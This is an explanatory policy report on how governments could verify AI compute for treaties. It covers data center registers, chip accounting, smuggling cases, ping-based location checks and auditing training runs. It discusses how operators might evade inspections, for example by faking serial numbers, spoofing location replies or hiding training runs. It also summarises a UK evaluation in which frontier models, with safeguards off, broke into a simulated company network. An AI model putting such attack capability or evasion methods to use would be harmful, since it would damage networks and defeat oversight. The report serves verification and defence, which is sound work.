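Electricity companies often hear about a large data center early, because it needs a connection before it can open. In July 2026 the grid operator PJM proposed a registry of large power users in 13 states, according to *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026). Federal regulators have since approved a requirement that utilities report customers of 50 MW or more to a registry, according to 商傳媒. *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Senate has passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act,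 which would go further by having the Energy Information Administration (EIA) add computing sites to a form it already uses for its regular energy statistics.

Requests to connect to the grid overstate what companies will build. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes charges and other measures meant to weed out speculative projects. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the Energy Department has asked for a way to track whether each project starts operating, shrinks or is canceled. Grid records can also miss real sites. A data center with its own gas turbines may draw little power from the grid, and one that takes over a closed factory may use the factory's existing connection.

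Building permits give an address, a floor area and often details of the backup generators. But they are spread across hundreds of local offices, and the applicant may be a shell company. A developer who converts an existing warehouse may need few new permits. Local officials may also have agreed to keep a project confidential. The October bill would make companies disclose whether a site's owners have signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials.

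Tax records can show who claims deductions for expensive servers, though the address on the return may be the company's head office rather than the data center. Customs declarations don't cover domestic purchases, and the recipient they list may be a trader who resells the machines.

Satellite images are best at finding large new sites. Epoch AI combines them with permits and company announcements, and estimates a site's power partly from the cooling equipment visible on and around the buildings. Even so, its catalog covers less than half of the world's AI compute. Images are much less useful for finding a few racks inside an office building, and they can't show who is renting the chips.

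Commercial directories are cheap and quick to consult, but they mostly list companies that want to be found, such as colocation companies looking for tenants. A bank or an AI developer with its own data center has no reason to advertise it. The Dutch register had a similar gap. Only three of its first 80 sites were enterprise data centers, which companies run for their own use.

### Estimating how many sites are on neither list

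Two imperfect lists can give a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose a register has 60 sites. A separate search of satellite images and permits finds 45, and 36 of those are already on the register. The register therefore contained 36 of the 45 sites in the search, or 80%. If it also contains 80% of all sites, the total is 60 ÷ 0.8, or 75:

total = (sites on the register × sites found by the search) ÷ sites on both

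Out of an estimated 75 sites, the two lists together name 60 + 45 − 36 = 69, so about six are on neither. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, the true total could be anywhere from 69 to about 82, even if chance is the only source of error.

The calculation depends on officials recognizing when two records describe the same site. If they overlook four matches because the permits name shell companies, the overlap falls to 32 and the estimate rises to 84. The European register makes such matches easy to miss because it records a site's municipality rather than its street address.

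It also assumes that being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other. Large sites tend to appear on both lists and small ones on neither, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the search found 40 large sites, including all 34 on the register, but only five small ones, of which two were among the register's 26. The totals are still 60 sites on the register, 45 found by the search and 36 on both. But estimating large and small sites separately gives 40 large and 65 small, for a total of 105 instead of 75. An estimate based on two matches is very uncertain, but the example shows that a single calculation for all sites can be far too low.

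Deliberate hiding breaks the assumption. An owner who keeps a site off the register will probably also put it in an ordinary-looking building, apply for permits under another name and disguise the cooling. Ten such sites would raise the true total to 85, but neither list would change, so the estimate would still be 75. The method is therefore nearly useless for estimating how many sites owners have hidden, though it can suggest how many a government has overlooked. A third source that the owner can't easily control, such as a tip from an employee or measurements of power flows on the grid, would help more than another calculation with the same two lists.

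### Sending people to look

In the example, the search found nine sites that were not on the register, and inspectors should probably visit those first. Some will be warehouses or data centers below the threshold, and the rest belong on the register. The search also missed 24 registered sites. Inspectors could visit a few of those to learn what kind of building is hard to identify from the images.

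The authority should also visit a random sample of registered sites, including ones whose returns look normal. An inspector can compare the reported capacity with the ratings on the transformers and cooling units, and would notice if a 10 MW site had reported 10 million kW. Because the sample is random, the authority can use the sample's error rate to estimate the register's. If three of 30 sampled returns are badly wrong, roughly a tenth of all returns probably are, although a sample of 30 leaves a wide margin of error.

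### Why an energy register is not yet an AI register

Even a complete and accurate energy register would lack much of what a treaty body needs, because a figure in watts doesn't distinguish AI chips from banking servers. The European form includes a measure of server capacity, but the Commission's assessment suggests this measure may have been too vague to capture the performance of GPU-based servers. In colocation centers, the landlord may collect the figures from tenants through an anonymous internal system, and could then report a total without knowing which tenant had which machines.

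Officials could use the energy data to decide where to ask first. AI servers draw far more power per square meter than ordinary ones, so ranking sites by installed power per square meter of computer-room floor would put many likely AI sites at the top of the list. But the assessment marked the power density of 80 sites as potentially unreliable, and a single row of AI servers would barely raise the average for a large mixed hall.

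The European Commission and the national governments must keep the details of individual sites confidential, so a treaty body would have no right to see them unless the law changed. The law would also have to require each site's entry to include the number and model of its AI chips, the companies that own them, and the customers that rent them in large blocks. The authority would have to get these details from the companies that own the machines.

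## Accounting for the AI chips

A national chip account works like the stock book of a warehouse. It starts with the chips already in the country, adds those that arrive, subtracts those that leave or wear out, and gives the number that should remain:

closing stock = opening stock + imports + domestic production − exports − chips scrapped or lost

Suppose a country with no chip factory starts the year with 40,000 AI chips. Over the year it imports 12,500, exports 2,000 and scraps 500, so its records should show 50,000 at the end. If inspectors then count only 49,000, 1,000 chips, or 2%, are unaccounted for. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts for uranium and plutonium.

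The account is much more useful if each entry lists serial numbers. With totals alone, the office would know that 1,000 chips were missing but not whose they were. And if smugglers took 1,000 chips out while another company brought in 1,000 without declaring them, the count would still come to 50,000. Checking the chips against a list of serial numbers would reveal both the missing chips and the undeclared ones. A sale between two companies in the same country doesn't change the total, but the office has to record it to know which company to ask about each chip.

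### Who has the records

No single company or agency can fill in the whole account.

| Entry | Who has the record | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Operators and other owners | Owners the office doesn't know about |
| Imports | Customs, server builders | Declarations that mention only a server |
| Transfers within the country | Sellers, buyers, distributors | Resale through small traders |
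| Exports | Customs, exporters | False descriptions and destinations |
| Scrapping | Operators, recyclers | Old chips sold rather than destroyed |
| Closing stock | Operators, then inspectors | Chips in storage or away for repair |

Most AI chips cross borders inside servers. A server builder mounts eight H100s on a board and puts the board in a chassis, which has its own serial number. The customs declaration describes the chassis. The chip maker knows the serial numbers of the chips it sold to the builder, and the importer knows the serial number of the chassis, but often only the builder's production records connect the two. A treaty could require builders to send the importing country a list of the chips in each server.

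Customs codes rarely distinguish AI servers from other servers. Countries share a six-digit system for classifying goods, and both kinds of server usually fall under the same code, 8471.50. A country can add its own digits to separate them, but importers would still choose the code, and customs officers would have to notice wrong ones. The declared value is a better clue. At 2025 prices, eight H100 chips alone cost about $250,000, far more than an ordinary server.

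Resale again interrupts the record of who holds the chips, because a finished server may pass through a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user, according to Tavenner. If the law requires both the seller and the buyer to report each sale, the office can start by investigating sales where a report is missing or the two reports conflict. This works only while each company is within the jurisdiction of that government or of another that shares its records.

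The hardest part of setting up a register is probably counting the chips already in use, because the register would start years after they went on sale. Millions of AI chips already exist and nobody appears to have tracked them centrally, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). An office would have to ask every operator for its inventory and compare the answers with the chip makers' old sales records. Those records will list the wrong owner, and perhaps the wrong country, for any chip that has since changed owners.

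### How well governments see the flow today

The United States has more reason than most governments to track these chips, and more ways to do it. Its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), uses licensing and trade data, intelligence, tips from industry and visits to buyers abroad. But a researcher quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says BIS still has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export.

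Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which gives a minimum for the number of chips smuggled. Estimating the total requires guessing what share of smuggling remains hidden. If the known schemes moved 100,000 chips, for example, the total would be 200,000 with half of the smuggling hidden and a million with 90% hidden. According to Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), this guess is the main source of uncertainty in the published estimates. It helps explain why Epoch AI's range for smuggling into China is so wide.

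The paperwork in smuggling cases can look ordinary. AI Frontiers describes a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A drug company that imports servers isn't suspicious in itself. C4ADS (2026), a research group that maps illicit trade, found in September that routes into China were still active, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Server builders' records may not be reliable either. In March, US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro on charges of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

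Singapore and Malaysia have both tried to learn more about the chip trade that passes through them. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would end up with servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers had gone to Malaysia, and a few days later a Singaporean minister said investigators didn't know whether they had stayed there. That July, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American high-performance AI chips or move them through the country. The permit would help Malaysia count the chips that leave, but not those that arrive and stay.

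Megaspeed, a cloud company at the center of the congressional hearings in early December 2026, was also based in Singapore. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) draws on a New York Times investigation of the company. A newly incorporated Singaporean entity took over Megaspeed in November 2023, three weeks after the United States blocked sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Four days after the takeover, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year and later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers could ship it the chips without a license because it was Singaporean on paper.

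Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspecting Megaspeed's data centers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving Nvidia chips from other companies. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang acknowledged for the first time at the hearing that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting them.

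Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire describes the answers as evasive and thinks investigators must now work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish, company by company, how many chips went to which data centers in past years. Huang said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that no company could stop smuggling alone. A government with only its own customs records would be in a weaker position than Nvidia, which at least knows what it sold.

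### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that an international agreement should rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory onward rather than on finding secret data centers. They assume the cheater is a government with billions of dollars to spend.

Such a government could split a training run across distant data centers that work on the same model. Developers are getting better at this distributed training, and a run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 MW of capacity. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, a determined state could afford it. Disguised cooling and more efficient chips would make the sites even harder to find.

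Searching for buildings also turns up data centers that aren't used for AI. In 2024, more than 80% of the power that data centers used went to other work. Some of the buildings run classified government networks, and their owners would resist inspection for reasons unrelated to AI. AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories, so an inspectorate could record each new chip there, at the narrowest point in the supply chain.

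The best reply is that tracking gives an inspectorate only one good chance to account for each chip. An untracked chip looks much like any other computer part, and Scher and Thiergart accept that it would be hard to find. Inspectors would then have to search for the data center that houses it. Large sites may still be visible, and Scher and Thiergart concede that searching could work for data centers with more than 50,000 chips. Tracking can also fail at the factory. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. TSMC would have recorded all of those chips under the wrong customer's name.

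Chips sold before the register began are another weakness. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the chips that exist when a treaty starts will make up only about 9% of the total two years later, but a large number of them could still train a dangerous model.

Most governments face a less stark choice. Malaysia can't station inspectors in a Taiwanese factory, so it would depend on other countries to tell it which chips were coming, but it can find the data centers within its borders. Scher and Thiergart say that focusing on data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, because companies are less able to hide things than states are, and they recommend using both methods internationally. Governments can also check the list of chips against the list of data centers. A small hall that draws 6 MW but has no declared AI chips deserves a visit, and so does a company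 that bought 5,000 chips but has no registered site to put them in.

### Counting a sample

Once the account lists the chips, inspectors have to check that they are there. Counting all of them would be slow, but random sampling works for missing chips much as it does for forbidden training runs in Shavit's scheme. Suppose an operator has declared 10,000 chips and 200 of them, or 2%, are missing. The chance that 150 random chips are all in place is 0.98^150, or about 5%, so

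chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

The sample size depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock. Checking 150 chips out of a million would also give a 95% chance of noticing that 2% were missing. But 2% of a million is 20,000 chips, which could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days if they were H100s. To have the same chance of noticing 200 missing chips in a stock of a million, inspectors would have to check about 15,000. A treaty should therefore base its sample size on a tolerable number of missing chips rather than a percentage.

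The calculation also assumes that chips go missing one at a time, while smugglers usually move whole servers. An inspector might open 19 servers with eight chips each and report having checked 152 chips. If 25 of the operator's 1,250 servers are missing, checking 19 at random gives only a 32% chance of noticing. The inspector should choose about 150 servers instead, and can read either one chip or all eight in each.

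The check depends on the operator not knowing in advance which chips the inspectors will examine. On average, only three of the 150 chips on the inspectors' list will be missing ones. An operator who received the list a week early could bring back those three or fake their serial numbers. The chance of detection would then fall from 95% to almost nothing, with nearly 200 chips still missing. Knowing only the date would also help an operator whose missing chips are working at an undeclared site nearby, who could return them to their racks for the day.

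Inspectors should therefore wait until they arrive to pick a random sample of serial numbers to check, and forbid moving chips between sites until they finish. They also need a way to verify each chip's identity electronically, because a label is easy to copy. Between visits, Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras in the data halls and joint checks of everything that enters or leaves the building. This would be a lot to ask of a commercial operator, and its customers may also object.

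A gap is a reason to ask questions rather than proof of smuggling. An operator may have sent a few failed chips back to the maker. If its records list them as away for repair and the maker confirms it, those chips are accounted for.

### Checking location from a distance

Chips can also help to show where they are. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends a message to a chip, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so

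greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km of the server. It might be in Singapore, Johor or Kuala Lumpur, but it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so several servers in different places give a better estimate than one.

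CSIS describes critics' concern that smugglers could deceive the system with proxies or artificial delays. Extra delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. An operator could still slow all its replies and blame the network, which would leave the inspectors unsure. A stolen key is a more serious threat, because smugglers who extracted the key from a chip in Shenzhen could have a computer in Johor answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart thought that existing chips were probably not secure enough to stop a capable state from extracting a key, and that more secure ones would take at least two years. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

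A chip that doesn't respond to the check is harder to interpret than one that responds from far away. It may be on its way to China, but it may also be switched off in a crate, or in a data center that its owner keeps off the internet for security. CSIS notes that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. If 5% of an operator's 10,000 chips are idle on a given day, those 500 would outnumber the 200 missing ones. Repeating the check over several weeks would help, since spare chips usually return to service eventually.

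The method also can't always identify which country a chip is in. Researchers have reached median errors below 100 km, which is usually precise enough. But parts of Johor, Malaysia, with large data centers are less than 100 km from Singapore, so someone could move a chip across the border without the system detecting it.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) judges methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise's team concluded that only pings and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria. Video inspections, chips mailed in for examination and companies' own inventory software did not meet the security criterion. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

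| Method | Accuracy | Cost | Access the host state must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper register | As good as the last honest report | Mostly staff and software | Companies' sales and inventory records |
| Physical count | Exact for the chips checked, on that day | Inspectors and travel for every visit | Entry to buildings at short notice |
| Ping checks | Roughly the country, when the chip answers | Low per chip once the servers exist | An outside connection for each chip, but no entry |

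CSIS estimates that ping checks would require a firmware update costing less than $1 million and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 trusted servers costing $2.5–12.5 million a year. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the policy research group IAPS, estimated that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. Even $12.5 million a year is only about the price of 400 H100s. CSIS adds that companies would have to pay for audits, incident response and other compliance work.

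Pings can't replace the register, however. A server can establish that a chip is near Kuala Lumpur, but checking whether it should be there requires a record of its intended location. CSET recommends that one body, such as BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party, keep track of each chip's intended location, even when the chip changes owners. It also recommends physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results, so the host state would still have to let inspectors into the building, though less often.

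### The American bill and Nvidia's software

Governments may soon learn more about how location verification works in practice. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use some means of verifying where the chips are. The original version gave exporters six months. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version that gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement.

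The committee's text also allows more than location trackers. Software, firmware, hardware or periodic audits at the buyer's site could all qualify, and the Commerce Department would choose among them. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so a buyer might have time to move chips before the auditors arrive. CSET, by contrast, thinks companies should be free to test different methods before BIS settles on any.

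As of December 5, 2026, the bill is not law, but lawmakers are negotiating over whether to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip measures that committee members want in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) criticizes this route for limiting debate about the proposal. The Senate has separately passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report illegal chip exports, according to Senator Warner's office in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). Their tips could expose chips that never respond to a ping.

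The industry has given mixed answers about whether tracking is possible. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could implement them (interview relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

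Nvidia has since deployed software called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told senators would help detect and prevent smuggling. When the company first described its plans for the software in December 2025, installation was optional. A voluntary program can help an honest operator show that its chips are in place, but smugglers have no reason to run it.

None of this would automatically help a host state account for the chips on its territory. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, companies would receive the location data and notify the American authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A Malaysian ministry would need a treaty or a Malaysian law to see data about chips in Malaysia. Some governments may not want the checks. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could reveal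 their location or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had a back door. A treaty body could probably persuade such governments more easily if neither Nvidia nor the US government ran the servers.

Even a perfect account of the chips would not show who is using them. Scott opened the December hearing by citing reports that Chinese developers had been remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A US rule issued in November restricts renting out chips for such remote use.

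## Auditing training runs and the companies that carry them out

Before Malaysian officials can audit the rented training run, they have to know that the Toronto developer exists. They then need the developer's description of the run and records from other sources to check it against.

### Which developers a government knows about

New York is building something close to a public register of AI developers. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and registration is already open, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). "Large frontier developers" must register. An amending bill introduced in January (New York State Senate, 2026) defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 FLOP and that, together with their affiliates, had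 revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the companies to file a statement with their names, their addresses in the state and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The companies renew the statement every two years. The office that runs the register publishes a list of those that have filed, and the companies share the cost of running the office. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The attorney general can seek larger penalties for a missing incident report or a false statement about risk, up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*.

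The register will identify companies rather than training runs. The law doesn't require registrations to include computation or the location of chips, although the office can ask for more information. The revenue test also leaves out a startup that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sold very little. Because the law covers only nongovernmental bodies, a military laboratory would not have to register.

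California's SB 53 has no comparable register. It requires developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send risk assessments to the state's emergency services office and report critical safety incidents, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) explains. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, with faster reporting if lives are in immediate danger. California's incident reports may go to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A treaty body would probably have to get them through the federal government because it is not among those recipients.

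Neither state's required report on a new model includes a FLOP figure. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' reports as identical, and New York's bill requires details such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Other governments use different triggers.

| Rule | What triggers it | What officials receive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
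| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP, plus $500 million in revenue for registration | Owners and contacts, risk summaries, incident reports | Registration before developing or operating a model in the state; incidents within 72 hours |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, plus $500 million in revenue for some duties | Risk assessments, incident reports | Incidents within 15 days |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice that a model has reached the threshold or will reach it | Within two weeks |
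| China, 2023 rules on generative AI | A public service that could sway opinion or mobilize people | Security assessment and algorithm filing | In practice, before launch |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023–25) | 10^26 FLOP, or a very large computing cluster | Training plans, security measures and test results; location and size of clusters | Continuing |

China's system covers training the least. It sets no computation threshold, and a developer that uses a model only internally does not have to file anything. The American order came closest to what a treaty would need, because it covered planned training runs as well as the clusters that could host them. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule on regular reporting.

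If the Toronto run uses 10^25 FLOP, it is too small for either state's law to cover. The developer would have to notify the European Commission if it planned to sell the model in Europe, but Malaysia would receive no notice. A host state could find such developers by asking operators for the names of customers that rent thousands of chips at a time and comparing those names with its own register.

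### Two estimates of one training run

Suppose Malaysia does this and asks the Toronto developer to describe its run. The developer declares a model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. It trained the model on 5.5 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Officials can turn these two figures into an estimate of the computation:

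FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The formula ignores some smaller computations. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, officials should count only the parameters in use.

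For the Toronto model, the result is 6 × 10^11 × 5.5 × 10^12, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The parameter count is fairly easy to confirm, since 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each make a 200 GB file. The token count is harder to confirm because a developer can train on the same data more than once, and only the training logs record how many times.

The second estimate comes from the hardware. The operator's invoice shows 10,000 chips for 29 days, which at 40% utilization comes to 10^25 FLOP, three times what the developer declared. The difference matters because the declared figure is well below the EU's threshold, while this estimate is at it. The difference is not yet evidence of cheating.

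| Possible explanation | Innocent or guilty? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips ran less efficiently than the assumed 40% | Innocent | Utilization logs; tokens processed per second |
| Chips stood idle during setup and repairs | Innocent | Scheduler and power records |
| The chips repeated some calculations to save memory | Innocent | The training code |
| The developer also ran experiments, failed attempts and tests | Usually innocent | Scheduler records; saved copies of the models |
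| The developer left later stages of training out of its count | A mistake or a violation, depending on the rule | Training logs; interviews |
| The developer let another company use some of the chips | Either | Contracts; user accounts |
| The developer understated the parameters or tokens | Guilty | The weights file; data logs |
| The developer trained a second model and didn't declare it | Guilty | Scheduler and power records; interviews |

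Low efficiency alone would explain the whole gap only if utilization had been about 13%, which would be poor for an experienced developer. Recomputation, in which chips repeat calculations, explains part of the gap. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a declared run of 10^25. At the same ratio, the chips here would have performed about 5 × 10^24 operations to train the declared model.

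The records of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, should show when the chips worked on the declared run. Suppose they show that the run used all 10,000 chips for 20 days. At full speed, the chips could have performed 1.7 × 10^25 operations in that time, so the declared 5 × 10^24 operations would be a utilization of 29%, which is low but believable.

In the remaining nine days, 10,000 chips at 40% utilization could perform about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly enough to train a second model of the same size. So even if the inspectors accept the developer's figure for the declared model, they still do not know whether the developer broke the rules. Scher and Thiergart call the next step compute accounting. The operator shows what its chips were doing for the rest of the time, and the inspectors work out whether the unexplained capacity is enough for a violation. Scher and Thiergart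 rated the feasibility of compute accounting as medium and thought it could be ready in less than a year.

### Power records, interviews and the finished model

Auditors can check the scheduler's records against the electricity meter. Ten thousand busy H100s and the rest of their servers draw about 13 MW. If the scheduler shows nine idle days but the hall kept drawing close to 13 MW, its records are wrong or incomplete. If the power dropped, the developer probably paid for chips it didn't use. The operator has its own reason to keep accurate power records because it pays for the electricity.

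If the hall was busy, the inspectors have to ask people what it was doing. Wasil and colleagues propose inspecting developers through interviews and reviews of documents, code and training records. Inspectors could speak separately to the engineers who booked the chips, ran the training and tested the model, and compare their accounts of the nine days. At a small company, only a handful of people may know the answer, and they may all have a stake in the result. Whistleblowers could help. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines why people in past cases came forward, to help governments design a whistleblower program for AI.

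Inspectors can also test the finished model. If it performs far better than other models trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, they have reason to recheck the developer's declaration, though the developer may have better data or methods. They also need to confirm that it is the model the developer trained and plans to release, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights files.

Governments have more experience with testing finished models than with any other part of an audit. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which describes a test in which the two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network with their safeguards switched off. Both broke into the network without human help in every completed run, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model,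 GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the models' cyber abilities. The test did not measure how much computation OpenAI used to train the models or establish where it trained them.

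In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In practice, the arrangement has been less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as de facto licensing. As of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported, so other governments would have little basis for relying on U.S. tests. New York has announced its own center to study whether AI systems are secure or open to manipulation, according to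 CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026).

The European Union has clearer legal powers. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand a developer's documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can also request access to the source code and order a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers have applied only since August 2, 2026. They cover models that developers place on the European market, so a treaty that limited training itself would need a broader law.

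### Checking a run without trusting the developer

Most of the records in the Toronto case come from companies that could have altered them. For an audit to be reliable even when the company or government is dishonest, it needs evidence that neither can easily fake.

Shavit started much of the research on this problem in 2023. Under his proposal, firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep a record of the data, code and settings that produced those weights. Inspectors could then pick a short stretch of the run, repeat it on their own chips and check whether they arrived at the next snapshot. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. Repeating 1% of the Toronto run would take 100 chips about ten days at 40% utilization.

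The inspectors would have to do this without learning the developer's trade secrets, and they would need to trust the snapshots. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review that sorts such methods by readiness, says that proof-of-training methods like Shavit's still need research. Nvidia's H100 can already check that its firmware is genuine and report this to an outside party. But Nvidia built these features to protect cloud customers, and they are not yet secure enough to resist a government that has physical possession of the chip.

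Software that keeps signed training records also exists, but only for much simpler work than training a model on 10,000 chips. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that runs a training job, records the model, data and settings, and signs the record so that a verifier can detect later changes. The prototype handles image classification and tabular data.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the methods could fit together. It divides the task into four checks. Inspectors confirm that declared models came from the declared training, that those models meet the rules, that known data centers have no unexplained activity, and that nobody has a hidden data center. A cheater would exploit the weakest check, so all four have to be done well.

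They propose six largely independent sources of evidence for these checks. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The idea is that each source could eventually be sufficient on its own, so the checks would still work if one failed.

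The study assumes that the inspected party may be a state determined to hide a violation, and that inspectors must protect confidential models, data and code. It considers only activity on the scale of thousands of advanced chips over several months. The Toronto run is roughly at the bottom of that range, since 10,000 chips do as much work in one month as about 3,300 chips do in three.

Baker and colleagues reviewed earlier research, interviewed 18 experts, and found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But they expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programs could start with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

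Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, reach a similar conclusion under harsher assumptions. They suppose that developers will be able to split training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to watch small data centers as well as large ones. They also assume that algorithms may improve quickly and that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty might still cover. On those assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would need purpose-built monitoring hardware in the data centers and a separate facility that both sides had inspected and trusted to analyze the results.

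Domestic audits can begin sooner than international ones, because the courts can punish a company that lies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. Auditors can check these through invoices, scheduler records, power bills and interviews, all ordinary tools for a tax inspector. Some governments may have private auditors do part of this work.

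### Early tests of power monitoring

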